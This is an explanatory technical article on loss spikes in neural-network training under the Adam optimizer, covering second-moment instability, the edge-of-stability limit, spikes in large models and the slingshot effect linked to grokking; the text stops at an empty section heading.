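# Loss spikes and the slingshot effect under the Adam optimizer, and whether they mark real stages of learning

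## Adam, confident classifiers and delayed generalization: the background

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors on a set of training examples. The optimizer is the rule that turns the slope of the loss into a step, and Adam is one of the most common. Training with Adam sometimes produces a loss spike, a sudden, large rise in the training loss that later subsides.

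In *The Slingshot Mechanism*, Thilak, Littwin and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the architecture behind current language models) with about 450,000 weights to do division modulo a prime number. By about step 300 the network had reached high accuracy on its training examples, and it went on to reach perfect accuracy with a loss near zero. Long afterwards the loss shot up, and the network got training examples wrong that it had already learned. It then recovered, and the pattern repeated in a rough cycle. Meanwhile, accuracy on held-out examples, which the network never trained on, started to improve only after 100,000 steps. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), who trained networks in the same way, found in *Grokking or Glitching?* that a spike raises the loss to the level of random guessing, which is ln 97, or about 4.6, when there are 97 possible answers.

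A loss spike may mean that the network learned something different, or only that the optimizer's steps became unstable. Both could also be true, since an instability might move the weights into a region where the network then learns something new. If the spike is only an instability, changing some numerical setting of the optimizer should remove it without affecting what is learned. If it marks a real stage, some property of the solution should change at the spike and stay changed. Candidates include the network's internal features and the local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of how degenerate the loss is around a solution. A neutral term for the event is a stage transition, a short interval between two longer periods of different behaviour, whatever its cause.

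### The Adam update

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built the optimizer around two running averages. At step $t$, separately for every weight $\theta$, Adam takes the gradient $g_t$ (the slope of the loss with respect to that weight) and computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2.$$

The first moment $m_t$ is a smoothed gradient, and the second moment $v_t$ is a smoothed squared gradient. Both start at zero, which makes them too small in the first steps. Adam therefore rescales each of them before it moves the weight:

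$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default settings are $\eta = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$, $\beta_2 = 0.999$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$. The correction factors are practically 1 after several thousand steps, so one can ignore the hats for late spikes.

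Dividing by $\sqrt{v_t}$ makes the step insensitive to the scale of the gradient. If every gradient were a hundred times larger, the numerator and denominator would both grow a hundredfold. A steady gradient of almost any size therefore moves a weight by about $\eta$ per step.

Adam's epsilon matters only when gradients become tiny. Adam multiplies the smoothed gradient by $\eta/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$. With $\eta = 0.001$ and $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, this factor approaches its maximum of $10^5$ when $\sqrt{v_t}$ falls far below $\epsilon$. Plain gradient descent at the same learning rate multiplies the gradient by 0.001, so Adam's multiplier can be a hundred million times larger.

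A weight still can't jump by $10^5$, because a large new gradient enters $v_t$ in the same step and pulls the multiplier down. Kingma and Ba worked out the case where the gradient has been zero at every earlier step. The new gradient enters $m_t$ at $(1-\beta_1)$ of its size and $\sqrt{v_t}$ at $\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$ of its size, so the step is at most $\eta(1-\beta_1)/\sqrt{1-\beta_2}$. At the default settings, that is about 3.2 times the learning rate. At $\beta_2 = 0.98$, the value in the division run, the same ratio gives only 0.7 times the learning rate. One weight moving by 0.003 is harmless. If such steps do damage, it is because many weights take them at once, perhaps several times in a row. For example, 450,000 weights that each move by 0.001 together cover a Euclidean distance of about 0.67.

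How fast can the second moment shrink? Suppose the gradient vanishes altogether. Then $v_t$ loses a factor beta2 at every step, its square root loses a factor $\sqrt{\beta_2}$, and the square root halves after

$$k = \frac{2\ln 2}{-\ln \beta_2}$$

steps. For beta2 = 0.999 this comes to about 1,390 steps, and for beta2 = 0.98 to about 69. The first moment, with beta1 = 0.9, halves in about 7. To see what this means over a long run, take a weight whose gradients had a typical size of 0.001 before they stopped. At the default beta2, $\sqrt{v_t}$ needs some 23,000 steps to fall to the size of Adam's epsilon, whereas at 0.98 it needs about 1,140. These are the fastest falls possible, because any new gradient adds to $v_t$.

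Much of the work on late training uses AdamW, a variant that handles weight decay differently. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The older method adds a term $\lambda\theta$ to the gradient, which is the slope of a penalty on squared weights. Under Adam that term then goes through the division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ as well, so that weights with a history of large gradients shrink less than the others, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, pointed out. Their remedy was to keep the decay outside the adaptive step:

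$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses this version, which multiplies the decay by the learning rate. The 2017 algorithm doesn't multiply $\lambda$ by the base learning rate, and it applies a common schedule to both terms. This difference changes what a reported weight decay means. At a learning rate of 0.001, a weight decay of 1 removes a thousandth of each weight per step in the first version and the entire weight in the second. When $\lambda = 0$, as in the division run, AdamW and Adam are the same algorithm.

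### Why the weights keep growing

A network's weights can keep changing after it classifies every training example correctly, because the loss can still fall. The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit $z_k$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, $p_k = e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the cross-entropy loss on an example is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class. Accuracy depends only on whether $z_y$ is the largest logit, but the loss also depends on the margin $\gamma$, which is how far $z_y$ lies above the largest other logit. With two classes, the loss is $\log(1+e^{-\gamma})$, which keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero.

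The gradient of this loss with respect to a logit is the probability minus the label: $p_y - 1$ for the correct class, and $p_k$ for each wrong one. In size, then, the correct-class gradient equals the residual probability, the total probability that the network still gives to wrong classes. Dividing the softmax through by $e^{z_y}$ shows how this depends on the margin:

$$1 - p_y = \frac{S}{1+S}, \qquad S = \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}.$$

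The closest rival contributes $e^{-\gamma}$ to $S$, and no other class contributes more. With $K$ classes, $S$ therefore lies between $e^{-\gamma}$ and $(K-1)e^{-\gamma}$, so at large margins the gradient shrinks as $\exp(-\gamma)$, up to a factor of at most $K-1$. With two classes, a margin of 5 gives a gradient of 0.0067, a margin of 10 gives $4.5\times10^{-5}$, and a margin of 20 gives $2\times10^{-9}$, which is smaller than Adam's epsilon. These values assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, and the rounding matters a good deal. The gradient on a last-layer weight is the logit gradient times the feature it multiplies, so it shrinks in the same way if the features keep their size.

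This gradient is small, but it keeps pointing toward larger weights. If a last layer without bias terms gets every example right, doubling its weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so no finite set of weights minimizes the loss. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that when gradient descent trains a linear classifier on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier gets entirely right, the weights grow with training time $t$ as $\log t$ while the loss falls as $1/t$. The paper extended the growth result to softmax cross-entropy with many classes, for almost all separable datasets. A single weight $w$ with loss $e^{-w}$ shows where the logarithm comes from. Its speed under gradient descent is $dw/dt = e^{-w}$, which gives $w = \log(t + c)$ for some constant $c$. As the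 weight grows, the margin increases and the gradient shrinks, so each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as long as the one before.

The direction of the weights also keeps changing. Under gradient descent it approaches that of the separator with the largest margin, but only at a rate of about $1/\log t$, so the classifier may keep improving long after the training error reaches zero. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Between epochs 2,000 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the training error stayed at 0% while the norm of the last layer rose from 25.9 to 27.54. Validation loss climbed from 1.01 to 1.18 while validation error barely moved, from 8.92% to 8.9%, so the loss was a poor guide to the network's accuracy even without a spike.

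Neither the direction nor the rate carries over directly to Adam. Soudry and colleagues trained a small linear example with Adam and found that it did not settle on the maximum-margin separator that gradient descent approached. As for the rate, logarithmic growth depends on steps that shrink along with the gradient, and Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$ undoes much of that shrinkage. Liu and colleagues observe that unregularized networks often outgrow the logarithm in practice, though they put the excess down to rounding error. (Thilak and colleagues, in their introduction, give Soudry's growth rate as linear in $t$. Their related-work section has the correct $\log t$.)

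### Sharpness and the largest stable step

Whether a step is too large depends on how curved the loss is. The standard illustration is gradient descent on the one-dimensional quadratic $f(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, which has its minimum at zero and curvature $a$ everywhere. The slope at $x$ is $ax$, so one step gives

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta a x_t = (1-\eta a)\,x_t.$$

The distance to the minimum shrinks only if $1-\eta a$ lies between $-1$ and $1$, that is, if $a < 2/\eta$. Above that limit, every step overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.09, the factor is $-0.8$ and ten steps reduce the error to about a tenth, whereas at 0.11 the factor is $-1.2$ and ten steps multiply the error by about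 six.

A network's loss has one dimension for each weight, and the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, describes its curvature. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent along each eigenvector of the Hessian behaves like the one-dimensional case, with the eigenvalue in place of $a$. Stability therefore depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, which must stay below $2/\eta$.

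Cohen and colleagues found that real networks routinely reach this limit. Under gradient descent on the full training set, sharpness tends to rise to $2/\eta$ and then hover there or slightly above. In one of their runs, with a learning rate of 0.01 and so a limit of 200, the weights began to oscillate once sharpness crossed the limit, at first too weakly to show in the loss. About 215 steps later the loss spiked, then resumed its decline, though no longer smoothly. Instability alone can therefore make a loss jump and recover, without Adam.

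However, this explanation has an obvious gap when applied to the late spikes in the division run. Cohen and colleagues also report that under cross-entropy the sharpness usually drops at the end of training. The second derivative of the loss, like the first, shrinks as margins grow, so gradient descent should become more stable just when the spikes begin. Adam differs because its step multiplier replaces $\eta$, so its stability depends on preconditioned sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after Adam's per-weight rescaling. A large enough multiplier can therefore make training unstable even where the curvature is slight.

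In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show Adam spiking on the quadratic $\tfrac{1}{2}\theta^2$, where gradient descent converges at any learning rate below 2. At learning rates far below that, Adam first lowered the loss steadily and then sent it sharply upward. The curvature here is 1, and the spike came when the step multiplier reached about 38 rather than 2, because the averaging in $m_t$ raises the limit by a factor of $(1+\beta_1)/(1-\beta_1)$, which is 19 at $\beta_1 = 0.9$. By the same rule, a multiplier of $10^5$ would make any curvature above $3.8\times10^{-4}$ unstable. A parabola with one parameter has no training data and nothing to generalize to, so Adam can produce a spike that doesn't mark a stage of learning. Spikes in networks may not all be of this sort, and the main reason for doubt is held-out accuracy.

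### Grokking

In the division run, held-out accuracy rose long after the network had fitted its training data. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name for this phenomenon. Each task was to predict missing entries in the table of a binary operation, such as division modulo 97. In this arithmetic the only numbers are 0 to 96, and $a \div b$ is the number $c$ for which $b \times c$ leaves remainder $a$ on division by 97. For example, $3 \div 2$ is 50, because $2 \times 50 = 100$, which leaves remainder 3. Leaving out division by zero, the full table has $97 \times 96 = 9{,}312$ entries. The experimenters trained the network on a random part of the table and tested it on the rest.

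The network was a two-layer transformer that received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no information about order or size. It could memorize the entries it saw, but it had to learn some regularity in the table to fill in the missing ones. When it trained on half of the table, its training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Held-out accuracy barely improved before step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to reach the same level.

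This delay depends heavily on the set-up. On another task, multiplying permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50% when the training share was around 25 to 30%. Weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed, compared with most of the other interventions. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on image, language and molecule tasks. They attribute it to a mismatch in how training loss and test loss depend on the norm of the weights. Training loss is low at any sufficiently large norm, whereas test loss is low only in a middle range. On that account, the size of the weights directly affects generalization, so the growth of the last layer matters for more than numerical stability.

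Power and colleagues used AdamW with a weight decay of 1 for most of their experiments. For the dramatic division curve, they switched to Adam without weight decay and extended the run to a million steps to show how late generalization can begin. Nothing in this configuration opposes the growth of the weights. Thilak and colleagues used the same configuration for the run with the spikes. In theory, grokking should hardly be possible under these conditions. Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate by Lyu and colleagues that plain gradient descent on cross-entropy, without weight decay, would need roughly $10^{100}$ steps to grok.

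## Early explanations of Adam's instability, 2018 to 2023

Researchers first suspected the second moment, $v_t$, because of a single-weight problem that involved neither late training nor spikes. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, first presented in 2018, showed that Adam can converge to the worst possible solution to this problem. They thought $v_t$ averaged over too few past gradients. Over the next five years, several groups traced other instabilities to $v_t$, but most of them thought it averaged over too many.

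### Non-convergence and AMSGrad

In the example, the weight $x$ must stay between $-1$ and $1$. The loss is $Cx$ on every third step, with $C$ larger than 2, and $-x$ on the other two. The losses over three steps add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best fixed choice is $x=-1$. Gradient descent reaches it because one push of size $C$ to the left outweighs two pushes of size 1 to the right.

Reddi and colleagues set beta1 to 0, so Adam divides each gradient by $\sqrt{v_t}$. They set beta2 to $1/(1+C^2)$, so the latest gradient dominates $v_t$ and every step is close to the learning rate in size, however large or small the gradient. With $C=3$, beta2 is 0.1. Once $v_t$ settles into a cycle, Adam repeatedly moves the weight 1.05 learning rates to the left, then 0.76 and 0.97 to the right, so the weight drifts to $+1$, the worst point in the range.

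The theorem extends beyond a beta2 of 0.1, a value nobody uses to train networks. For any fixed beta1 and beta2 with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, a condition that the default settings meet, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average loss stays above that of the best fixed choice forever. Neither momentum nor Adam's epsilon prevents this. The result also exposed an error in Kingma and Ba's convergence proof, which had assumed that the step multiplier never grows.

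Reddi and colleagues' remedy, AMSGrad, makes that assumption true. It divides by the largest second moment so far,

$$\hat v_t = \max(\hat v_{t-1}, v_t),$$

where the hat now marks this running maximum instead of the bias correction. The multiplier can then stay level or fall, but it can't creep upward while gradients vanish, as Adam's does late in training.

*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (2026) supports the theorem with another problem on which Adam fails, this time with derivatives bounded both above and below. The order matters in this result, since the betas are chosen first and the problem is then tailored to them. Bai and colleagues cite a more reassuring 2022 result by Zhang and colleagues, which shows that Adam can reach the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero if the learning rate decays and beta2 is large enough. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate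 Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) gives simple non-convex problems on which AMSGrad, too, can end up at a maximum. Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*.

### Out-of-date second moments in Adafactor

Reddi and colleagues took their example of the trouble caused by too short an average as a reason to prefer a large beta2. Shazeer and Stern (2018) found in *Adafactor* that a large beta2 also carries a risk. Adam stores $m_t$ and $v_t$ for every weight, so it needs three times the memory of the weights alone. To save memory, Adafactor keeps only row and column sums of the squared gradients for each weight matrix and drops momentum.

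Shazeer and Stern found that a transformer trained without momentum needed a warm-up, an initial phase in which the learning rate climbs gradually. They trained the model to translate English into German and scored it with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With a warm-up, the model did about as well without momentum as with it. Without a warm-up, it scored 23.1 with momentum and 0.1 without.

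They then varied beta2 in the version without momentum. With beta2 at 0.999, the model scored 25.6 with a warm-up and 0.1 without one. With beta2 at 0.9, it scored 18.4 with a warm-up and 15.6 without one. The 25.6 comes from the paper's table, but its text gives 23.6. The shorter average, at 0.9, made training worse overall, consistent with Reddi and colleagues, while the longer average, at 0.999, made training much more dependent on the warm-up.

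Shazeer and Stern's explanation was that a slowly decaying $v_t$ rests on gradients from far back. If the network is changing fast, $v_t$ may lie well below the current squared gradient, and Adam then takes a larger step than intended. To check this, they measured, over all the weights in a matrix,

$$\text{RMS}_t = \sqrt{\text{mean}\left(g_t^2/\hat v_t\right)},$$

with $\hat v_t$ again the bias-corrected second moment. This should stay near 1 if the second moment keeps up. In the matrix they plotted, it did so at a beta2 of 0.9 and fluctuated widely at 0.999. The large updates might have been a result of the instability and not its cause, but Shazeer and Stern took these measurements in runs with a warm-up, which were stable. They also tried a direct intervention called update clipping, which divides the whole update by $\text{RMS}_t/d$ whenever $\text{RMS}_t$ exceeds a threshold $d$. With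 $d=1$, clipping greatly reduced the instability in the run without a warm-up. With $d=2$ it didn't help.

One can work out how oversized a step can get. Ignoring the bias correction, and provided that $\beta_1^2 < \beta_2$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\frac{|m_t|}{\sqrt{v_t}} \le \frac{1-\beta_1}{\sqrt{(1-\beta_2)(1-\beta_1^2/\beta_2)}}$$

for any sequence of gradients whatever. Without momentum, a beta2 of 0.999 allows steps of up to 31.6 times the learning rate, while 0.9 allows only 3.2 times. With beta1 at 0.9 and beta2 at 0.999, the ceiling is 7.3. Momentum therefore hides much of the problem, which fits Shazeer and Stern's guess that removing it had unmasked a weakness already present in Adam. In the division run, where beta2 is 0.98, the ceiling is just 1.7.

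### How beta1 and beta2 select the behaviour

The failures Shazeer and Stern reported occurred at the start of training. Ma, Wu and E (2020), in *A Qualitative Study of the Dynamic Behavior for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, studied spikes that keep returning after the loss has become small. In most of their experiments, they computed the gradient on the full training set at every step, so an unlucky batch could not have caused the spikes in those runs. When they used Adam's default settings to train a network to distinguish two classes of CIFAR-10 photographs, with 1,000 per class, its loss spiked repeatedly.

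Ma and colleagues wrote $\beta_2 = 1 - a\eta$ and $\beta_1 = 1 - b\eta$, so $a$ and $b$ measure how quickly each average discards old gradients. They varied $a$ and $b$ and found three kinds of behaviour. The table gives their example of each at a learning rate of 0.001, and its last column is the step ceiling from the inequality above.

| beta1 | beta2 | Behaviour late in training | Largest possible step |
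|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.999 | Large recurring spikes | 7.3 learning rates |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | Small, fast oscillations at low loss | 1 learning rate |
| 0.999 | 0.9 | High loss that blows up | No ceiling, apart from Adam's epsilon |

The last column partly explains the pattern. With equal betas, no weight can move by more than the learning rate in one step. When beta1 is far above beta2, $m_t$ still contains old, large gradients that have already dropped out of $v_t$, so the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$ can become very large.

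Ma and colleagues found the same three regions in a wider sweep on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They trained a network with six hidden layers while varying $a$ and $b$ each from 0.1 to 100, which puts the betas between 0.9 and 0.9999. Training was most stable where $a$ and $b$ were similar. They also trained a larger image classifier on batches of 1,000. It had large spikes late in training at the default settings, but converged smoothly and faster with similar betas. Training still reached a low loss in all of these experiments. The spikes mainly made it hard to choose when to stop, which matters when a network is meant to solve an equation to high precision.

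One early explanation was that Adam can't settle at most minima. At a minimum, the gradient is zero, so the step multiplier rises to its maximum, $\eta/\epsilon$. Without momentum, the minimum is then stable only if its curvature is below $2\epsilon/\eta$, which is $2\times10^{-5}$ at the default settings. Few minima are that flat, so the optimizer keeps moving around them.

Ma and colleagues noted that cross-entropy may be an exception because its curvature shrinks near the minimum, although Adam's growing multiplier can offset this. They used the square loss in all their experiments, including classification. The division run uses cross-entropy, and its betas are less mismatched than the defaults, with $1-\beta_1$ equal to 5 times $1-\beta_2$ instead of 100 times. Their map therefore can't be used to predict how the division run should behave.

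*Beyond Quadratic Loss* (2026) returns to the idea that spikes depend on the two averages having different lengths. Ma and colleagues had located their regions by experiment, whereas the 2026 paper studies how the lengths of the averages set the boundaries, including on losses steeper than quadratic.

### The stability limit for Adam

Training approaches a minimum without reaching it, so a useful criterion has to apply at any point during training. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) developed one in *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, a sequel to the 2021 work on plain gradient descent. Adam's multiplier changes at every step, which rules out the simple overshooting calculation, so they treated the multiplier as constant over a short stretch of training.

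Freeze $v_t$ at its current value, and let $P$ be the diagonal matrix whose entries are the denominators $\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon$. On a quadratic loss with Hessian $H$ and its minimum at zero, the gradient is $H\theta$, and this "frozen Adam" computes

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)H\theta_{t-1}, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta P^{-1}m_t.$$

Now rescale each weight by the square root of its own denominator. With $\phi_t = P^{1/2}\theta_t$ and $n_t = P^{-1/2}m_t$, the same two equations become

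$$n_t = \beta_1 n_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}\,\phi_{t-1}, \qquad \phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \eta\, n_t.$$

This is ordinary gradient descent with momentum on a loss whose Hessian is $P^{-1/2}HP^{-1/2}$. The largest eigenvalue of that matrix is the preconditioned sharpness.

It remains to find the largest eigenvalue that momentum can tolerate. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $a$ (no longer Ma and colleagues' $a$), write $x_t$ for the distance from the minimum. The previous step shows that $\eta n_t = x_{t-1} - x_t$, which removes the momentum from the equations:

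$$x_{t+1} = \left[1+\beta_1-\eta(1-\beta_1)a\right]x_t - \beta_1 x_{t-1}.$$

Solutions behave like $r^t$, where $r$ is a root of

$$r^2 - \left[1+\beta_1-\eta(1-\beta_1)a\right]r + \beta_1 = 0.$$

The two roots multiply to $\beta_1$, which is below 1. While they are complex, both have size $\sqrt{\beta_1}$ and the distance shrinks. As $a$ increases, the roots become real and negative, and eventually one of them reaches $-1$. Beyond that point the weight overshoots by more each time. Setting $r=-1$ gives the limit:

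$$a_{\max} = \frac{2}{\eta}\cdot\frac{1+\beta_1}{1-\beta_1}.$$

Without momentum this is the familiar $2/\eta$. At a beta1 of 0.9 it is $38/\eta$.

Momentum raises the limit because when a weight overshoots at every step, its gradient alternates in sign, and a running average with beta1 at 0.9 cancels all but one nineteenth of it. Past the limit, however, momentum makes the error grow faster. At 10% above $38/\eta$, the larger root is about $-1.77$, so ten steps multiply the error by about 300, compared with about six for plain gradient descent at 10% above its own limit.

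These results hold for frozen Adam on a quadratic loss, and Cohen and colleagues tested whether they also apply to ordinary Adam on a neural network. They first took a frozen $v_t$ from step 1,100 of a run and used it to retrain the network from scratch. The preconditioned sharpness rose to $38/\eta$ and stayed there. They then trained the network with ordinary Adam on CIFAR-10, computing every gradient on the full dataset. The preconditioned sharpness again settled near the limit at several learning rates, several values of beta1, and beta2 values of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999.

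Preconditioned sharpness levelled off below the limit when the learning rate was extremely small or the gradients came from small batches, and it stayed lower as batches got smaller. It did reach the limit under AMSGrad, as it did under the other optimizers, because the curvature of the loss can grow even though AMSGrad's multiplier can't.

In 200 steps of training examined closely, the weights began to oscillate when the preconditioned sharpness rose above the limit. At a small learning rate, the gradients then became large and raised $v_t$, which lowered the multiplier. The preconditioned sharpness dropped back below the limit and the oscillation died away, while the raw sharpness kept rising. At a larger learning rate, the oscillation instead carried the weights to a region where the loss was flatter in many directions.

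This second outcome resembles the "catapult" known from plain gradient descent. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates a catapult with two weights whose product has to match a target. At a learning rate of 0.95, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and the weights then settle where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2.11. Optimizer instability can therefore leave the network at a different kind of solution, though a flatter solution needn't classify anything differently. Cohen and colleagues found that larger learning rates and larger beta2 led to both flatter solutions and lower test error. They declined to claim that one caused the other.

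The limit of $38/\eta$ has since become standard. Bai and colleagues derive it again and add a distinction between brief crossings of the limit, which produce the small oscillations that Cohen and colleagues mostly saw, and sustained crossings, which produce spikes. A sustained crossing requires $v_t$ to stop responding to the gradient for a while.

### Spikes in large language and image models

Meanwhile, spikes had become an expensive problem. Google's language model PaLM, with 540 billion weights, had roughly 20 during training according to *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes for large runs, and dozens according to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Molybog, Albert and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 paper reports that the PaLM team went back to a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of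 data. The spike didn't return, even when the team later fed the skipped batches to the model. It must therefore have come from the combination of certain batches with the state of the run at that moment, not from the data alone.

Molybog and colleagues at Meta looked for that state in four of their own language models, with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion weights. All four used AdamW with beta1 at 0.9, beta2 at 0.95 and epsilon at $10^{-8}$. The two smallest models had no spikes, and the 65-billion model had moderate ones. The 546-billion model, which also used by far the largest batches, had prominent spikes late in training. Most of these subsided by themselves within about a dozen steps.

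Within each layer, Molybog and colleagues compared the actual update, $m_t/(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)$, with the ratio $m_t/\sqrt{v_t}$, which omits Adam's epsilon. In healthy training, successive gradients on a weight are close to independent, and both quantities have a bell-shaped distribution across the layer. But when gradients hardly change from step to step, the ratios cluster near $+1$ and $-1$, and their distribution has two peaks. They found layers with two peaks in the larger models but none in the two models whose loss never spiked.

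In their account, a spike starts in the early layers. Once these have learned good features, their gradients shrink. Around two spikes in the largest model, four layers had gradient norms well below $10^{-8}$. When gradients are this small, Adam's epsilon dominates the denominator and the updates shrink to almost zero. The weights in such a layer barely change, and large batches average away the noise, so the gradient is nearly the same at every step. The distribution of the ratio becomes two-peaked, but this has no effect as long as epsilon suppresses the updates.

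But later layers keep changing, and eventually a batch arrives that requires different early features and lifts the gradient above epsilon. For a steady gradient of $10^{-10}$, the update is about 1% of the learning rate, and for one of $10^{-7}$ it is about 91%. The whole layer then starts to move together at nearly full step size. This raises the loss and the gradients, which sets more weights moving. The chain reaction ends when the gradients have become large and erratic enough to lose their correlation. In the recorded spikes, early-layer gradients jumped one step before the loss. The theory also explains why skipping batches worked, since skipping removes the rare batch that starts the chain reaction.

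Molybog and colleagues attribute the damage to a great many weights moving at once in a poor direction, which differs somewhat from Shazeer and Stern's mechanism. With beta1 at 0.9 and beta2 at 0.95, the step ceiling is about 1.2 learning rates, so hardly any single weight can take an oversized step. The argument that this leads to divergence is the weakest part of the paper. Molybog and colleagues model the Hessian as the square of a random matrix and conclude that the safe learning rate shrinks in proportion to the number of weights, a limit that would be impractical for any large run. They also say that they can't explain why the loss sometimes fails to recover, and that a comparison with an optimizer other than Adam is missing. Their observations about early layers and Adam's epsilon have held up better, and Bai and colleagues still cite them.

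In the same month, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) returned to Shazeer and Stern's explanation in *Stable and low-precision training for large-scale vision-language models*. They trained CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, for 20,000 steps with batches of 16,384 and a learning rate that warmed up over the first 5,000 steps. Spikes became more frequent with larger models, larger batches and higher learning rates. Lowering beta2 from 0.999 removed the spikes, but lowering it too far slowed learning.

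Wortsman and colleagues then tracked $\text{RMS}_t$ in the patch embedding, the layer that turns small squares of the image into vectors. Of the 30 loss spikes they detected, 28 came between one and eight steps after a jump in $\text{RMS}_t$. They put the probability of a loss spike falling in such a window by chance at 1%. In the other transformer layers the same measure predicted nothing. As a remedy they carried update clipping over to AdamW, dividing the learning rate for each weight matrix by $\text{RMS}_t$ whenever it exceeds 1, and called the result StableAdamW. (Adafactor in its original form had by then lost favour for large runs, partly because AdamW performed better.)

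The evidence here is stronger than a correlation, because changing beta2 made the spikes disappear. It also extends Shazeer and Stern's earlier result, which found instability only without momentum and without a warm-up. But changing beta2 doesn't always prevent spikes, since Molybog and colleagues' largest model spiked with beta2 already at 0.95. Wortsman and colleagues also didn't explain why the gradient in the patch embedding suddenly grows. An out-of-date $v_t$ accounts for the size of Adam's response to that growth, but something else must cause the growth.

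Some loss spikes have a known trigger. *COPUS* reports spikes when a training run switches to a larger batch size. The learning rate increases with the batch size while $v_t$ still reflects the old gradients, which pushes Adam past its stability limit for a few steps. These spikes disappear within a few steps, as do the others in the same runs.

*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a language model with 300 billion weights, refines PaLM's remedy. It separates narrow spikes, which last a few steps and have minimal effect on performance, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near chance. When the training system detects a spike, it skips that update and mixes the data back in at random later, with the aim of preserving both the model's progress and the data. The report describes steady gains on benchmarks with this method, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network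 needs spikes to learn, at least for narrow ones. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* says it is still an open problem whether the spikes of large language models are catapults, crossings of the stability limit or escapes from one region of low loss to another.

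## The slingshot effect as first reported, 2022 to 2024

Teams training large models mostly wanted to get rid of spikes, but in June 2022 Thilak and colleagues at Apple suggested that spikes might help a network generalize. In the division run, held-out accuracy began to rise around the time the spikes set in. The group named the pattern after a slingshot because they thought the optimizer was flinging the weights into a new region. Slingshots resemble the catapult known from plain gradient descent, but they come late in training and repeat, while a catapult happens once, early on, and results from a large learning rate.

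### The phases of the cycle

The transformer in the division run had two layers of width 128, with four attention heads each. Thilak and colleagues trained it on batches of 512 examples with a learning rate of 0.001, beta1 at 0.9, beta2 at 0.98, Adam's epsilon at $10^{-8}$ and no weight decay. They tracked the norm of the last layer's weights, and they measured how much each layer's features changed in a single step,

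$$\frac{\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert}{\lVert h_t\rVert},$$

where $h_t$ is the layer's output after step $t$. A full slingshot runs as follows:

1. Some time after the network classifies every training example correctly, the last-layer norm starts to grow rapidly. Training loss stays near zero, and the features hardly change.
2. The network suddenly gets some training examples wrong, and the training loss spikes.
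3. The features of both layers change rapidly.
4. The norm stops growing and stays on a plateau while the training loss fluctuates wildly. Later the growth resumes.

The features keep changing during the plateau, so any learning in a cycle may happen after the spike rather than during it. The measure also gives features that swing back and forth during an unstable stretch as high a score as features that move steadily toward new values.

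Held-out accuracy usually jumped when the norm stopped growing and levelled off. In the division run this happened only after 100,000 steps. Held-out loss fell at first, then rose, and finally dropped rapidly to zero, but held-out accuracy did not reflect these changes until late. Liu and colleagues saw the same association when they repeated the division experiment in 2026. Each spike came with a jump in held-out accuracy, which reached 100% after 500,000 steps.

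The plateau is the least consistent part of the cycle. In one of Thilak and colleagues' convolutional networks, the norm sometimes fell. Liu and colleagues found that the norm kept growing through the spikes in a fully connected network without normalization. It alternated between growth and plateaus when they added layer normalization (which rescales each example's features to a standard size) just before the last layer. This pattern may therefore depend partly on the architecture.

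### Other networks, data and optimizers

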